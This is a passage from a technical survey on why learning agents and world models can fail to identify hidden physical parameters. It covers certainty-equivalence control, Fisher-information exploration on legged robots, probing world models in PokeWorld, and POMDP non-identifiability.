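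Borkar and Varaiya's controller is given a finite set of candidate dynamics that includes the true one, each labelled by a parameter α. For each candidate it has a fixed policy φ(α), such as the best policy if that candidate were the true one. At each step it finds the maximum-likelihood estimate, the α that makes the transitions so far most probable, and takes the action that φ(α) prescribes. Engineers call this certainty equivalence, because the controller acts as if its estimate were certain.

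Borkar and Varaiya showed that the estimate converges to some value α* for which

p(s′ | s, a, α*) = p(s′ | s, a, α₀), where a is the action that φ(α*) takes in state s

and α₀ is the true value. The final estimate correctly predicts what happens under the actions the controller now takes. It may be wrong about every other action, and the controller can go on taking the same actions for ever without finding out.

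### How an agent gets stuck

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions in one of two worlds, A or B. Action 0 succeeds 50% of the time in both worlds. Action 1 succeeds 90% of the time in world A and 10% of the time in world B. The agent is in world A, but it initially considers the two worlds equally likely, and it tries action 1 first.

This first try has a 10% chance of failing. A failure is nine times as probable in B as in A, so it multiplies the odds of B against A by nine. The agent then switches to action 0, the best action in B. Each outcome of action 0 is equally probable in both worlds, so the odds never change again. The agent succeeds half the time, as it would expect to in B, when it could be succeeding 90% of the time.

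The agent gives up on action 1 as soon as the action's failures outnumber its successes, which can happen even after an early success. In world A, the chance that the agent ever gives up on action 1 is 0.1/0.9, or about 11%.

In world B, the agent cannot get stuck on the wrong answer. As long as it favours A, it takes action 1, which usually fails and soon corrects the estimate. Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the error goes only one way. Let J(α, π) be the long-run average reward of policy π under the dynamics α, let J*(α) be the highest average reward possible under α, and let π* be the best policy for the final estimate α*. That estimate is right about everything that happens under π*, so

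J*(α*) = J(α*, π*) = J(α₀, π*) ≤ J*(α₀)

An agent that settles on a wrong estimate may therefore underestimate the best reward it could earn, but it never overestimates it. Revising the estimate whenever a prediction fails, as SCOUT does, would not help the agent in the example, because action 0 has the same outcome probabilities in both worlds.

According to Mete and colleagues, Mandl found in 1974 that this problem cannot occur if any two candidates make different predictions for every state and every action. The example fails this condition at action 0, and the cart fails it at a push of zero. *On incomplete learning and certainty-equivalence control* describes the same problem for a continuous unknown, the sensitivity of an outcome to the chosen control. With positive probability, the estimates converge to a value at which the chosen control gives no further information about the unknown,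 and that value can differ from the true one.

### A bias toward better worlds

Since the errors all lean toward worlds with low rewards, Kumar and Becker proposed in 1982 to lean the other way. Their controller chooses the α that maximizes

b(t)·J*(α) + Σ log p(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ, α)

where b(t) grows without limit as the number of steps t increases, but more slowly than t. The first term favours worlds in which the agent could do well, and the second is the usual log-likelihood.

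In the example, one failure gives B a lead of ln 9, or about 2.2, in log-likelihood. The best success rates are 0.9 in A and 0.5 in B, so the bonus favours A by 0.4·b(t). If b(t) is the natural logarithm of t, the bonus exceeds B's lead at about step 243, and the agent tries action 1 again. In world A, that try will probably succeed, and the agent will continue with action 1. In world B, it will probably fail, and the agent won't try action 1 again until about step 59,000.

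These occasional tries lose so little reward over time that the long-run average reward is the best possible. Mete and colleagues prove that, with a suitably scaled logarithmic bonus, the total loss over T steps grows only in proportion to log T.

Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimistic World Models* that world models have a similar weakness. An agent like DreamerV3 fits its model to past experience and then trains its policy entirely inside that model, which resembles certainty equivalence. They added a training loss that makes imagined transitions more probable if they lead to better results than expected. On Atari100K, a set of video games to be learned from little experience, this raised DreamerV3's average score from 97% to 153% of the human level. In much longer runs on two games where rewards are rare, it nearly doubled the score on one and made no difference on the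 other. The games' physics does not vary, so the results concern exploration in general rather than dynamics gaps.

### The same fault in recorded data

An encoder that learns from recordings of other agents can have the same problem. Suppose an expert in world A always takes action 1 and an expert in world B always takes action 0. The encoder can use the actions alone to distinguish their recordings, without learning anything about outcomes. If a new agent in world A begins with action 0, the encoder will identify the world as B.

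Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2020), in *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration*, call this MDP ambiguity. They wanted to train a version of VariBAD on logs from ordinary agents that had each learned a single task. Such data are ambiguous if the recordings from two different environments could also have come from one environment under two different policies. In the example, world A could have produced both sets of recordings, since action 0 succeeds half the time there too. Even unlimited data from the same two experts would not show whether there are two worlds or one.

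The ambiguity disappears if, for every pair of environments, both sets of recordings contain some state and action that has different consequences in the two. Whether recordings meet this condition without special effort depends on the task. In one of their tests, a simulated robot moves to a fixed goal in varying wind, which affects nearly every step, so any recording reveals it. In another, the robot must escape from a circular room with a single opening somewhere along a semicircle. Each trained agent heads for its own room's opening, so its recordings seldom show what happens where other rooms have theirs.

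Their general solution is policy replaying. For each environment, they repeatedly pick a random policy from all the trained ones, including those trained in other environments, and record a run. The recordings from every environment then come from the same mixture of policies, so the choice of actions no longer reveals the environment. In the two-world example, both actions would appear in both sets of recordings, and only the outcomes of action 1 would differ. Replaying had little effect in the wind task, but without it the agent performed poorly in the escape task.

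If the environments differ only in their rewards, reward relabelling achieves the same thing without new runs. Dorfman and colleagues take a path recorded in one environment and recalculate its rewards with another environment's reward function. This is valid because the agent would have followed the same path in both.

Relabelling does not work when the dynamics change, because the agent would have taken a different path. An agent that walked out through an opening in one room would have hit a wall in another, and nothing recorded after that point would apply. Finding the new path requires running the policy again in the second environment or predicting the path with an accurate model. Rerunning the policy is easy in a simulator, but on real robots it could mean running a policy trained for a light body on a heavy one.

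### Encoders that absorb behaviour

*Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Nakhaeinezhadfard, Scannell and Pajarinen, 2024), a later paper, tries to remove the expert's habits from the latent during training. The method trains a generator to imitate the recorded actions, given the state and the encoder's latent. If the latent reveals how a particular expert behaves, the generator can produce a narrow range of actions, so the encoder is trained to make the generated actions as varied as possible. This partly conflicts with recognizing the environment, since a latent that identifies the environment also identifies the expert who made the recording. A second loss keeps the latents of different environments apart.

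In four of their tests, a simulated hopper or walker had to run as fast as possible with altered masses or friction. The encoder first used recordings of an expert already trained on the test task, which would not exist in practice, and then the agent's own attempts. The scores below are for masses and frictions within the training range, on a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an expert 100. The comparison is with an offline version of PEARL.

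| Task | PEARL, expert's recordings | PEARL, own attempts | New method, expert's recordings | New method, own attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mass | 89 | 88 | 99 | 100 |
| Hopper, friction | 79 | 66 | 87 | 93 |
| Walker, mass | 53 | 37 | 78 | 71 |
| Walker, friction | 56 | 37 | 64 | 56 |

On the walker, PEARL lost 16 and 20 points when it had to rely on its own attempts, while the new method lost 7 and 9. The new method was also better with the expert's recordings, so only part of its advantage comes from coping with the change of policy. Across the eight tasks, the extra loss tended to help more where the experts behaved more differently from one another, but with so few tasks the correlation was not statistically significant. No training loss can make up for missing experience. If nobody has recorded action 1 in world B, the encoder cannot learn what that action does there.

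Another problem arises if the expert saw something the recording leaves out. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who chooses treatments partly by signs of severity that never enter the medical record. Severity affects both the treatment and the recovery, so the record does not show what the treatment itself achieves.

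A model fitted to such data learns

p(s′ | s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a, c) · p(c | s, a)

where the sum runs over the hidden contexts c. The last factor depends on the expert. Suppose the two experts' recordings are pooled without a note of which world each came from. Action 1 then succeeds in 90% of its recorded uses, because the expert used it only in world A. An agent that cannot tell the worlds apart and always takes action 1 will succeed only half the time if both are equally common.

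Venkatesh and Malikopoulos correct the expected rewards with proxy variables, recorded quantities that carry information about the hidden context. The proxies must vary enough with the context for the calculation to be reversible. But their transition model is still an average over the expert's behaviour, and they state that the planner cannot recover how the dynamics depend on the context.

### Measuring what an action reveals

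When the agent can still collect data of its own, it can choose actions for what they will reveal. The standard measure of this is Fisher information, the expected square of the rate at which the log-likelihood changes with the parameter:

F(θ) = E[(∂ log p(data | θ) / ∂θ)²]

For the cart, a push u provides (u·Δt/σ)² of information about g/m, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Each push increases the precision of a Bayesian agent's belief by the same amount. By the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimator can have a variance below 1/F.

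With several unknown parameters, F becomes a matrix, and large pushes are no longer enough to identify them. Let r = g/m, and suppose the cart also has an unknown drag d, so that its velocity v changes by (r·u − d·v)·Δt per step. If a controller brakes the cart with u = −5v, the change is −(5r + d)·v·Δt, which depends on r and d only through 5r + d. A cart with r = 1.0 and d = 0.1 therefore slows down exactly like one with r = 0.8 and d = 1.1 from any initial speed. As in Borkar and Varaiya's result, the controller learns only how the cart behaves under its own braking rule.

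This gives the matrix an eigenvalue of zero. Each eigenvalue measures the information about one combination of parameters, and here the data contain no information about one combination of r and d. Changing the rule to u = −2v for a while would distinguish the two carts, because 2r + d is 2.1 for one and 2.7 for the other.

### A robot that moves to be measured

In *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025) used Fisher information to plan the movements of a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. They strapped a 4.7 kg payload to it, about a third of the robot's weight. Their method, SPI-Active, estimates the mass, centre of mass and rotational inertia of the robot's trunk, and how its motors lose torque at high loads.

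In the first stage, the robot performs a set of hand-designed movements and ordinary walking. A search algorithm then fits a simulator's parameters to the recorded motion. In the second stage, SPI-Active looks for a command sequence of about 40 seconds that minimizes the trace of F⁻¹, which is the sum of the lowest possible variances of the parameter estimates. F depends on the true parameters, which are unknown, so the calculation uses the first-stage estimates. The commands set the robot's speed, turning, body tilt and gait, and an existing walking policy carries them out. SPI-Active then repeats the identification with the new data.

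Sobanbabu and colleagues trained policies in the resulting simulators and ran them on the real Go2. The table gives each policy's error relative to that of a policy trained on the manufacturer's model with the payload added.

| Simulator used for training | Forward jump | Turning jump | Following a speed | Following a body tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's model plus payload | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
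| Same, with wide randomization | 1.75 | 1.40 | 1.06 | 0.85 |
| First-stage estimates | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Second-stage estimates | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

The first stage barely helped with body tilt, probably because ordinary movements reveal little about the parameters that matter for it. On the forward jump, the robot's error was 3.6 cm, lower than when the second stage used random commands, so the benefit of the second stage does not come only from having more data.

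The estimates were less accurate than these results suggest. The estimated trunk mass rose by only 2.44 kg, about half the payload's mass. Estimates for two of the three moments of inertia grew far more than the payload could explain, and Sobanbabu and colleagues suspect that the robot still did not pitch and roll enough to separate the parameters. The fitting procedure also penalizes departures from the manufacturer's values, which may have kept the mass estimate too low.

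### Choosing which parameters to learn

SPI-Active's designers decided in advance which parameters mattered. In *Learning What Matters* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the robot learns which ones matter as it explores. The simulated robots had between 31 and 119 unknown physical parameters, most of which had little effect on the data.

Their method, QOED, first calculates the Fisher matrix at the current estimates and discards combinations with small eigenvalues. From the parameters that contribute to the remaining combinations, it selects a set k that are not too similar in their effects. The others, n, are nuisance parameters. QOED then rewards the robot for increasing the trace of

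F_kk − F_kn · F_nn⁻¹ · F_nk

The first term is the information we would have about the selected parameters if the nuisance parameters were known. The second term subtracts the part we lose because changes in the nuisance parameters could explain the same effects equally well.

The braking cart shows why the second term is needed. Let S be the information about the drag d, so that F_nn = S. Because u is always −5v, the other entries are F_kk = 25S and F_kn = 5S. The first term alone would make braking look 25 times as informative about r as about d. Once the second term is subtracted, the information about r is 25S − (5S)²/S = 0.

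In simulation, QOED's dynamics predictions had 22% less error than those of a version without the correction, and 35% less than those of a method that maximizes total information about all parameters. The average error in the parameters was often almost the same. On a simulated humanoid, QOED selected only 16 of the 119 parameters, but these accounted for 53% of the prediction error.

In one hardware test, a robot arm had to estimate the mass, inertia and friction of three cubes by handling them, pick out the one with the most friction and balance the stack. An error of 2 cm in the centre of mass was enough to topple the stack. QOED succeeded in 89% of trials, the version without the correction in 17%, and the version that maximizes total information in 8%. According to the description, each method had 18 trials, but no whole number of successes out of 18 rounds to 8%.

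In the other test, a four-wheeled vehicle had to reach a goal with a broken front axle or while towing a cart full of rocks. QOED spent 52.5% of its exploration time on mass and friction before turning to the wheels and the pull of the cart. The two alternatives spent nearly 90% of their time on mass and friction, and often crashed because their estimates of the other parameters were poor.

### What information costs

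An informative action can be a bad one for the task. After one failure of action 1, the agent in the two-world example gives world A a probability of 10%, so another try succeeds with a probability of only 18%, compared with 50% for action 0. On average, the try yields 0.32 fewer successes than action 0. The agent should make it if it has at least 13 tries left in which to use what it learns, and otherwise stay with action 0, even though it may be in world A. Easley and Kiefer (1988) proved more generally that, in some problems, an agent that values future rewards less than present ones never learns the truth if it follows the best strategy.

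Adding an information reward to the task reward can also distort what the agent learns to do. In simulations by Yu, Wang and colleagues, the method that maximizes total information produced weaker policies because it put too much weight on gathering information.

On a robot, informative actions can cause falls and damage. SPI-Active's most informative commands made the Go2 move faster and pronk (leap off all four feet at once) more often, which puts a heavy load on the motors. Sobanbabu and colleagues commanded an existing walking policy because a policy trained purely to explore can move erratically, and they penalized command sequences that made the simulated robot fall. They tested only the method's first stage on a humanoid, the Unitree G1, where it reduced speed-tracking error by 13%. They left the second stage for future work because of the humanoid's many joints and the danger of a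 fall.

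## When the sensors hide the difference: PokeWorld

An informative action helps only if the agent's sensors register its effect. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PokeWorld, a simulated environment for tracing what happens to physical information between the sensors and a model's predictions. In PokeWorld, a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and contact stiffness.

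A model's predictions may fail to reflect one of these quantities because the sensor data do not reveal it, the model has not learned it, or the model has learned it but does not use it. Better training can fix the last two problems. If the data do not reveal the quantity, the agent needs another sensor or has to act differently.

### Where each quantity shows

The object's velocity v follows

m·dv/dt = f_c − γ·m·v + f_w, with f_c = k·d^(3/2)

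where m is the object's mass, γ its drag coefficient and f_w the force from the arena's walls. The contact force f_c pushes the object away from the finger. It depends on the contact stiffness k and on d, the depth to which the finger presses into the object. Each episode draws a mass between 0.5 and 3, a drag coefficient between 0.5 and 4, and a stiffness between 500 and 6,000.

The effect of drag is visible when the object glides freely. Both outside forces are then zero and the mass cancels, so the speed decays as v(0)·e^(−γt). After 0.8 seconds, an object with the lowest drag still has 67% of its initial speed, and one with the highest drag has 4%.

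An object's mass can be inferred from how it responds to a push. The same force applied for the same short time changes the speed of the heaviest object a sixth as much as that of the lightest.

Stiffness shows up almost only in the contact force. A stiffer object pushes back harder in a collision but for a shorter time, so it leaves with nearly the same speed as a softer one would. If we ignore damping, the peak force at a given collision speed is proportional to k^(2/5), where k is the stiffness. The stiffest object therefore produces a peak force 2.7 times as high as the softest one, and its contact time is shorter by the same factor.

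Every 0.05 seconds, the simulator provides a small greyscale image, the finger's position and velocity, and a set of touch readings. The touch readings include the highest force within each step, because an average would smooth out the peak that reveals the stiffness.

### What a network can recover from the data

Tan and colleagues first trained a recurrent network to estimate each quantity from 16 steps of data, or 0.8 seconds, using the true values as labels. The network always received the finger's commands as well. They scored it by R² on new episodes. A score below 0 means the network did worse than always guessing the average. The scores below are for contact windows, in which the finger touches the object during at least two of the 16 steps.

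| Data | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's path, taken from the images | 0.41 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| Same, plus finger motion and touch | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Object's exact state, plus finger motion and touch | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The network could not estimate stiffness at all until it had the extra sensors. For drag, a different action helped far more than better sensors. Even with the object's exact position and velocity, the network scored only 0.63 on contact windows, where pushes largely hide the slowing that drag causes. When the finger let the object glide, the network scored 0.99 from the images alone.

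### What a world model learns

The next step was to train world models on 4,000 episodes without giving them any of the three values. In each model, an encoder turns the sensor data from one step into a vector called an embedding. A predictor reads the embeddings and actions so far and predicts the embeddings 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead. Some versions also had to predict the finger's motion, the touch readings or both. Tan and colleagues then froze each model and trained a linear probe to read the physical quantities from the predictor's internal state. On contact windows, the probes scored as follows:

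| Inputs | Predicted besides embeddings | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | nothing | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | nothing | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Images | finger motion | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Images | touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Images | finger motion, touch | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Images, finger motion, touch | finger motion, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

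The stiffness score did not change when the model only received touch readings. It rose to 0.43 when the model had to predict them without receiving them, and to 0.50 when the model did both.

The cause is the training objective. Encoding a quantity reduces a model's squared error only if that quantity changes the average outcome the model has to predict, and stiffness hardly changes future images. Adding touch as an input does not help, because the prediction targets are the encoder's own outputs. If the encoder leaves out the touch readings, they are also missing from the targets, and the predictions get no worse. SCOUT's outcome encoder could collapse for a similar reason.

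To check this explanation, Tan and colleagues varied the weight of contact steps in the touch-prediction error. In single training runs, the stiffness score fell from 0.49 at the usual weight of 4 to 0.31 at 1, 0.10 at 0.25 and zero when those steps were left out of the error.

The probe also recovers velocity better when the model predicts further ahead. An object's velocity barely affects the next image but strongly affects the image 16 steps later. In models that received only images, the probe's score for velocity was 0.43 when three separate outputs all predicted the next step, and 0.78 when they predicted 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead.

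The best stiffness score, 0.50, is well below the 0.78 that the recurrent network reached with the same sensors. This suggests that the model failed to learn some of the available information, or stored it in a form that the probe could not read. A nonlinear probe also scored 0.50.

However, the recurrent network's scores show only what one network achieved, so a low score does not prove that the information is missing from the data. Without the extra sensors, that network received only the object's path and scored −0.03 for stiffness. The model that received images and predicted touch scored 0.43, and its images also showed the finger, whose recoil depends on the contact force. When Tan and colleagues added the true physical values to a world model's training targets, the probe scored 0.73 for mass, 0.46 for drag and 0.92 for stiffness, all higher than the recurrent network's scores with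 the same sensors.

### Readable and used

Since a probe cannot show whether a model uses what it stores, Tan and colleagues also measured how much each forecast changes with a physical quantity, and divided this by how much the true outcome changes:

S = (slope of the forecast) / (slope of the true outcome)

Both slopes control for the starting state and the other two quantities. A ratio of 1 means the forecast depends on the quantity as the physics does, and 0 means the forecast does not depend on it.

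For drag, the model with all inputs and targets had a ratio of 1.04 on free glides. Its forecasts were somewhat too short overall, but they shortened with drag at the right rate. Yet the probe's score for drag, though better on these glides than on contact windows, was well below the recurrent network's 0.99.

These results are compatible. The distance an object glides in 0.8 seconds is its speed multiplied by a factor that falls from 0.66 at the lowest drag to 0.24 at the highest. This product is enough for the forecast, so a model can store it without storing the factor separately. A linear probe cannot recover the drag from the product because it cannot divide by the speed.

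Tan and colleagues trained a model with extra targets, each isolating one physical quantity. For drag, the target was the change in the logarithm of a gliding object's speed over four steps, which equals −0.2γ. They compared this model with one that had no extra targets and one that received the true values of these quantities as inputs. All three models also received the object's position and velocity.

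| | Mass | Stiffness | Drag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score, no extra targets | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Probe score, extra targets | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Slope ratio, no extra targets | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Slope ratio, extra targets | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Slope ratio, true values as inputs | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.55 |

The slope ratios cover how a push affects an object at rest (mass), how a push affects the peak force (stiffness) and how far an object travels after the finger withdraws (drag). The extra targets made mass and drag much easier to read from the models, but the forecasts still depended little on either. On free glides, the probe read drag almost perfectly from the model with extra targets, yet that model predicted that objects with more drag would glide further. Stiffness was the exception, because peak force was one of the quantities the models had to predict.

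None of the three models predicted the effect of a push well. On a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is the error from predicting no effect, their errors were between 0.65 and 0.72, worse than the 0.51 that always predicting the average effect would have scored.

Changing the output network's training objective reduced the error. Tan and colleagues froze the model with extra targets and trained a new output network on the difference between pushing and not pushing. Its error was 0.19, compared with 0.34 for an identical network trained on the same examples to predict future embeddings. Giving the embedding-prediction network the true mass, drag and stiffness lowered its error only to 0.33. They conclude that the output network's training objective limits such predictions more than the information stored in the model does.

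That conclusion holds for overall accuracy but not for the use of mass. The new objective also cut the error to 0.19 on the model without extra targets, but the slope ratio for mass stayed at 0.06. Most of the improvement therefore did not come from using mass. With extra targets, the ratio rose to 0.60. To use mass, the system needed both a model that had learned it and an output network trained on the effects of actions.

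Other work also shows that a model may or may not use the information that can be read from its internal state. In *JEPA-x* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026), additional training targets made an object's position easier to read without substantially reducing the drift of 20-step forecasts. But *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* found that world models of two Atari games did use the information a probe could read, since shifting a model's internal state in the direction the probe had found changed its predictions accordingly.

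### Force on a real robot

Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison of inputs and targets on RH20T, a collection of recordings from real robot arms. The dataset has no labels for mass, drag or stiffness, so they tested whether a probe could estimate the force at the robot's wrist. They trained the models on 2,947 recordings from one arm and scored the probes on 12 tasks that the models had not seen.

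| Inputs | Predicted besides embeddings | Current force | Force 0.4 s later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | nothing | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Images | pose, force | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Images, pose, force | nothing | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Images, pose, force | pose, force | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Images, pose, force | untrained model | 0.91 | 0.38 |

The untrained model scored 0.91 on the current force because a network with random weights still passes on much of its input. Training it to predict only embeddings destroyed the information about the force. Training it to predict the force as well preserved that information and raised the score for future force from 0.38 to 0.47, about the same as the score of a recurrent network trained directly on the sensor data (0.46).

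Unlike in PokeWorld, training the model to predict touch was not enough without a touch sensor. The model that received only images was also trained to predict force, but the probe could not recover force from it. The 96 by 96 pixel images probably show too little of what happens at the point of contact, and a training target can only make a model keep information that its inputs contain.

### When infinite data are not enough

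A mathematical argument can prove that data lack some piece of information, but no experiment with a network can, because a better network might find it. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (Zhang, Amin and colleagues, 2026) gives such a proof for partially observable MDPs (POMDPs).

Suppose a machine can be healthy, worn or stopped, and the agent sees only whether it is running. If it stops, a mechanic has it running and healthy again by the next hour. Here are two models of what happens in each hour of running:

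| Event | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy machine stays healthy | 60% | 40% |
| Healthy machine becomes worn | 20% | 40% |
| Healthy machine stops | 20% | 20% |
| Worn machine keeps running, still worn | 40% | 60% |
| Worn machine stops | 60% | 40% |

In model 1, wear is less common but more serious. Under both models, though, a newly repaired machine has a 20% chance of stopping in the first hour, 24% in the second and 19.2% in the third. The models also agree for every later hour, because a worn machine in model 2 behaves exactly like a machine in model 1 that is equally likely to be healthy or worn. Every possible record of running and stopping therefore has the same probability under both models, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Repairing the machine early would not help, since it would be healthy afterwards in both models.

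The general result covers any number of states and actions. If two hidden states produce observations with the same probabilities, then under some technical conditions there is a second model that has different transition probabilities and is not just the first model with its states renamed. Both models predict the same observations for every sequence of actions, so any method of estimating the model from data gives the same answers, on average, whichever model is true. If the distance between the models is Δ, the method's average error is at least Δ/2 for one of them, even with infinitely many recordings.

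This is worse than the case of Borkar and Varaiya's controller, where an action that the controller had stopped taking would have exposed the error. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) presents an algorithm that determines which of the two cases applies to a given pair of models, if they belong to a class where the history determines the hidden state. The algorithm searches the pairs of states that the two models can reach together for one where some action has different outcome probabilities. In one example, the models differ only in what the agent sees if it runs to the end of a corridor, so an agent that always waits never learns which model is right. In three of four test environments, the original policy's data could not distinguish the models, but adding the action that the algorithm identified made them distinguishable each time.

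As with the cart's mass, the ambiguity matters only if the reward depends on what is hidden. An agent rewarded for each hour the machine runs can ignore it, but if running a worn machine spoils the product, the best action depends on how likely the machine is to be worn. After two hours without a stop, that probability is 36% under model 1 and 71% under model 2.

Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, construct a similar pair of models and make the same distinction between goals defined by observations and goals defined by hidden states. In their experiments, expectation–maximization, a standard method for fitting models with hidden states, consistently found models that predicted future observations correctly but had the wrong internal probabilities.

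Another sensor can remove the ambiguity, as a vibration sensor would in the example if its readings differed between healthy and worn machines. Zhang, Amin and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated probabilities shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n observations when every hidden state has its own distribution of observations and the data meet several other conditions. One of those conditions is that past observations contain enough information about the current hidden state. Without it, the number of observations needed can grow exponentially with the number of states.

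Outside knowledge can also settle which model is right. If the manufacturer's tests show that a worn machine stops 60% of the time, they rule out model 2 before the agent collects any data.

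## When the current state already reveals the context

Sometimes the agent doesn't need a context encoder because its current state already contains most of the evidence about the context. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) describes a grid world with a hidden wind that pushes the agent the same way throughout an episode. An agent crossing the open floor drifts downwind, so its position is evidence of the wind's direction. Once it is against the downwind wall, the wind cannot move it any further, so a strong wind has the same effect as a weak one. In both situations, knowing the wind would barely improve a prediction of the next state.

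Smirnov and colleagues use the term "implicit identification" for cases where the current state reveals the context in this way, so that even a model without memory can use the evidence. *Context is Everything* (Evans, Thankaraj and Pinto, 2022) had earlier used the same term for inferring a latent variable from past transitions.

Implicit identification makes a common experiment harder to interpret. Researchers randomize a simulator's physics and compare world models with and without a context encoder. If the encoder barely improves the predictions, it may have failed to infer the context, or the current state may already have revealed it.

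### Predictive headroom

Smirnov and colleagues measure how much there is to add. Predictive headroom is the information that the context θ provides about the next state when the model already knows the current state and action:

I(θ; s′ | s, a) = E[log p(s′ | s, a, θ) − log p(s′ | s, a)]

The first term is the log-probability of the next state under the true dynamics. The second is its log-probability under the best possible prediction without θ, which averages over the contexts, weighting each by how often it occurs with that state and action. On average, no context encoder can improve on this prediction by more than the headroom.

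Suppose the wind blows east or west with equal probability and always moves the agent one cell. In a cell that the agent reaches equally often in both winds, knowing the wind direction provides ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information. In a cell near the east wall where the wind is blowing east on 95% of visits, it provides only 0.20 nats, although the wind moves the agent just as far.

Headroom can therefore be low because the contexts barely differ in their effects or because the state reveals the context. To separate these causes, Smirnov and colleagues first calculate the value of knowing the context over a fixed set of states and actions, keeping every context at its original probability. They then weight the states and actions by how often the agent visited them. If the value falls, the agent spends much of its time where the context matters less, such as beside walls. Finally, they weight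 each context by how often it occurred with each state and action, which gives the headroom. A large fall at this step suggests that the state reveals the context.

The separation conditions in the theory of latent MDPs do not account for this last effect, because they compare only the contexts' dynamics, not how often each context leads to a given state.

### Two causes of low headroom

Smirnov and colleagues tested three simulated environments, with 5,000 episodes of random actions in each setting. Two of them use an empty room of 6 by 6 cells:

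- In Wind, the hidden context sets the direction of the drift along each axis and the probability that it moves the agent one cell.
- In Resistance, it is the probability, up to 0.9, that an action fails and leaves the agent as it was.
- In Attractor, a point moves on a plane while one of four hidden corners pulls on it. The state consists of the point's position and velocity.

The table gives the value of knowing the context, in nats:

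| Environment | Fixed states and actions | Visited states and actions | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

Wind and Resistance have similar headroom for different reasons. In Wind, the agent's time beside walls reduces it by 29%, and weighting the contexts by how often they occur removes 88% of the rest. In Resistance, knowing the context helps little to begin with, because only three of the seven actions can change anything in an empty room, so on most steps failure makes no difference. Even when an action can have an effect, the outcome is still largely random, and knowing the probability of failure provides only about 0.15 nats.

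If all four corners are equally likely in the Attractor, knowing the corner provides 1.006 nats of information out of a possible 1.39 (ln 4). This calculation leaves out reflections at the boundary. Without them, the corner has the same effect on the next step everywhere, so the first two figures are identical.

Widening a parameter's range does not reliably increase headroom. A stronger wind makes the contexts differ more, but it also carries the agent downwind sooner.

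Uneven data can lower headroom too. Episodes in Wind end when the agent reaches a goal in the far corner, so winds that blow toward the goal probably contribute fewer transitions. If a few contexts dominate the data, a model can predict the context without any evidence from the state. The Attractor doesn't have this problem because all its episodes have the same length.

### Erasing the evidence

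If the current state contains the evidence about the context, changing the state should remove that evidence. Smirnov and colleagues reset the agent in Wind to a random position at regular intervals without changing the wind. Headroom rose from 0.078 nats without resets to 0.411 with a reset every 10 steps and 0.723 with one every 2 steps.

In the Attractor, moving the point to a random position every 10 steps raised headroom only from 0.112 to 0.143. Also setting the point's velocity to zero at each move raised headroom to 0.473. The velocity matters because it accumulates the corner's pull. When the point starts from rest near the centre, the pull adds about 0.22 to its velocity along each axis in 10 steps, roughly twice the typical effect of the random actions and noise. The pull moves the point by only about 0.06 in that time, which is hard to notice when starting positions vary by up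 to 0.5 in each direction.

The resets also put the agent in places it would otherwise have visited less often, so lost evidence does not explain the whole increase in Wind. This matters less in the Attractor, where knowing the context helps about equally almost everywhere.

Other environments store information about the past in artifacts, which Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) define in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* as observations that guarantee earlier ones. A folded page, for example, guarantees that the reader once saw it unfolded. They prove that a history containing an artifact can lose at least one observation without becoming less informative about the next. In one of their navigation tasks, a simple learner that had 16 weights per action and could see the shortest path earned more than one that had 64 weights and could not see it. The comparison favours the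 smaller learner, because a visible path also shows where to go. Drift in the wind is weaker evidence than an artifact, because an agent can reach the east side even when the wind is blowing west.

### Interpreting an encoder's gain

In Wind, an encoder that improves the average log-probability of the next state by 0.07 nats has achieved nearly all of the available improvement. With resets every 2 steps, the same gain would be only a tenth of what was available. An encoder can therefore infer the context well and still produce a small gain, and a task with randomized physics may not require inference. DALI's 4% gain on the walker could reflect either a weak encoder or little room for improvement.

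A large gain can also mislead, because headroom compares ideal predictors, whereas a real network may fail to use evidence in its input. Smirnov and colleagues point out that an encoder can still make learning easier when headroom is low. They recommend measuring the information in the inputs separately from the errors of the trained models.

### Random actions and single steps

All the headroom figures come from agents that acted at random, so their actions contained no evidence about the context. A trained policy visits different states, and its actions may depend on the context it has inferred.

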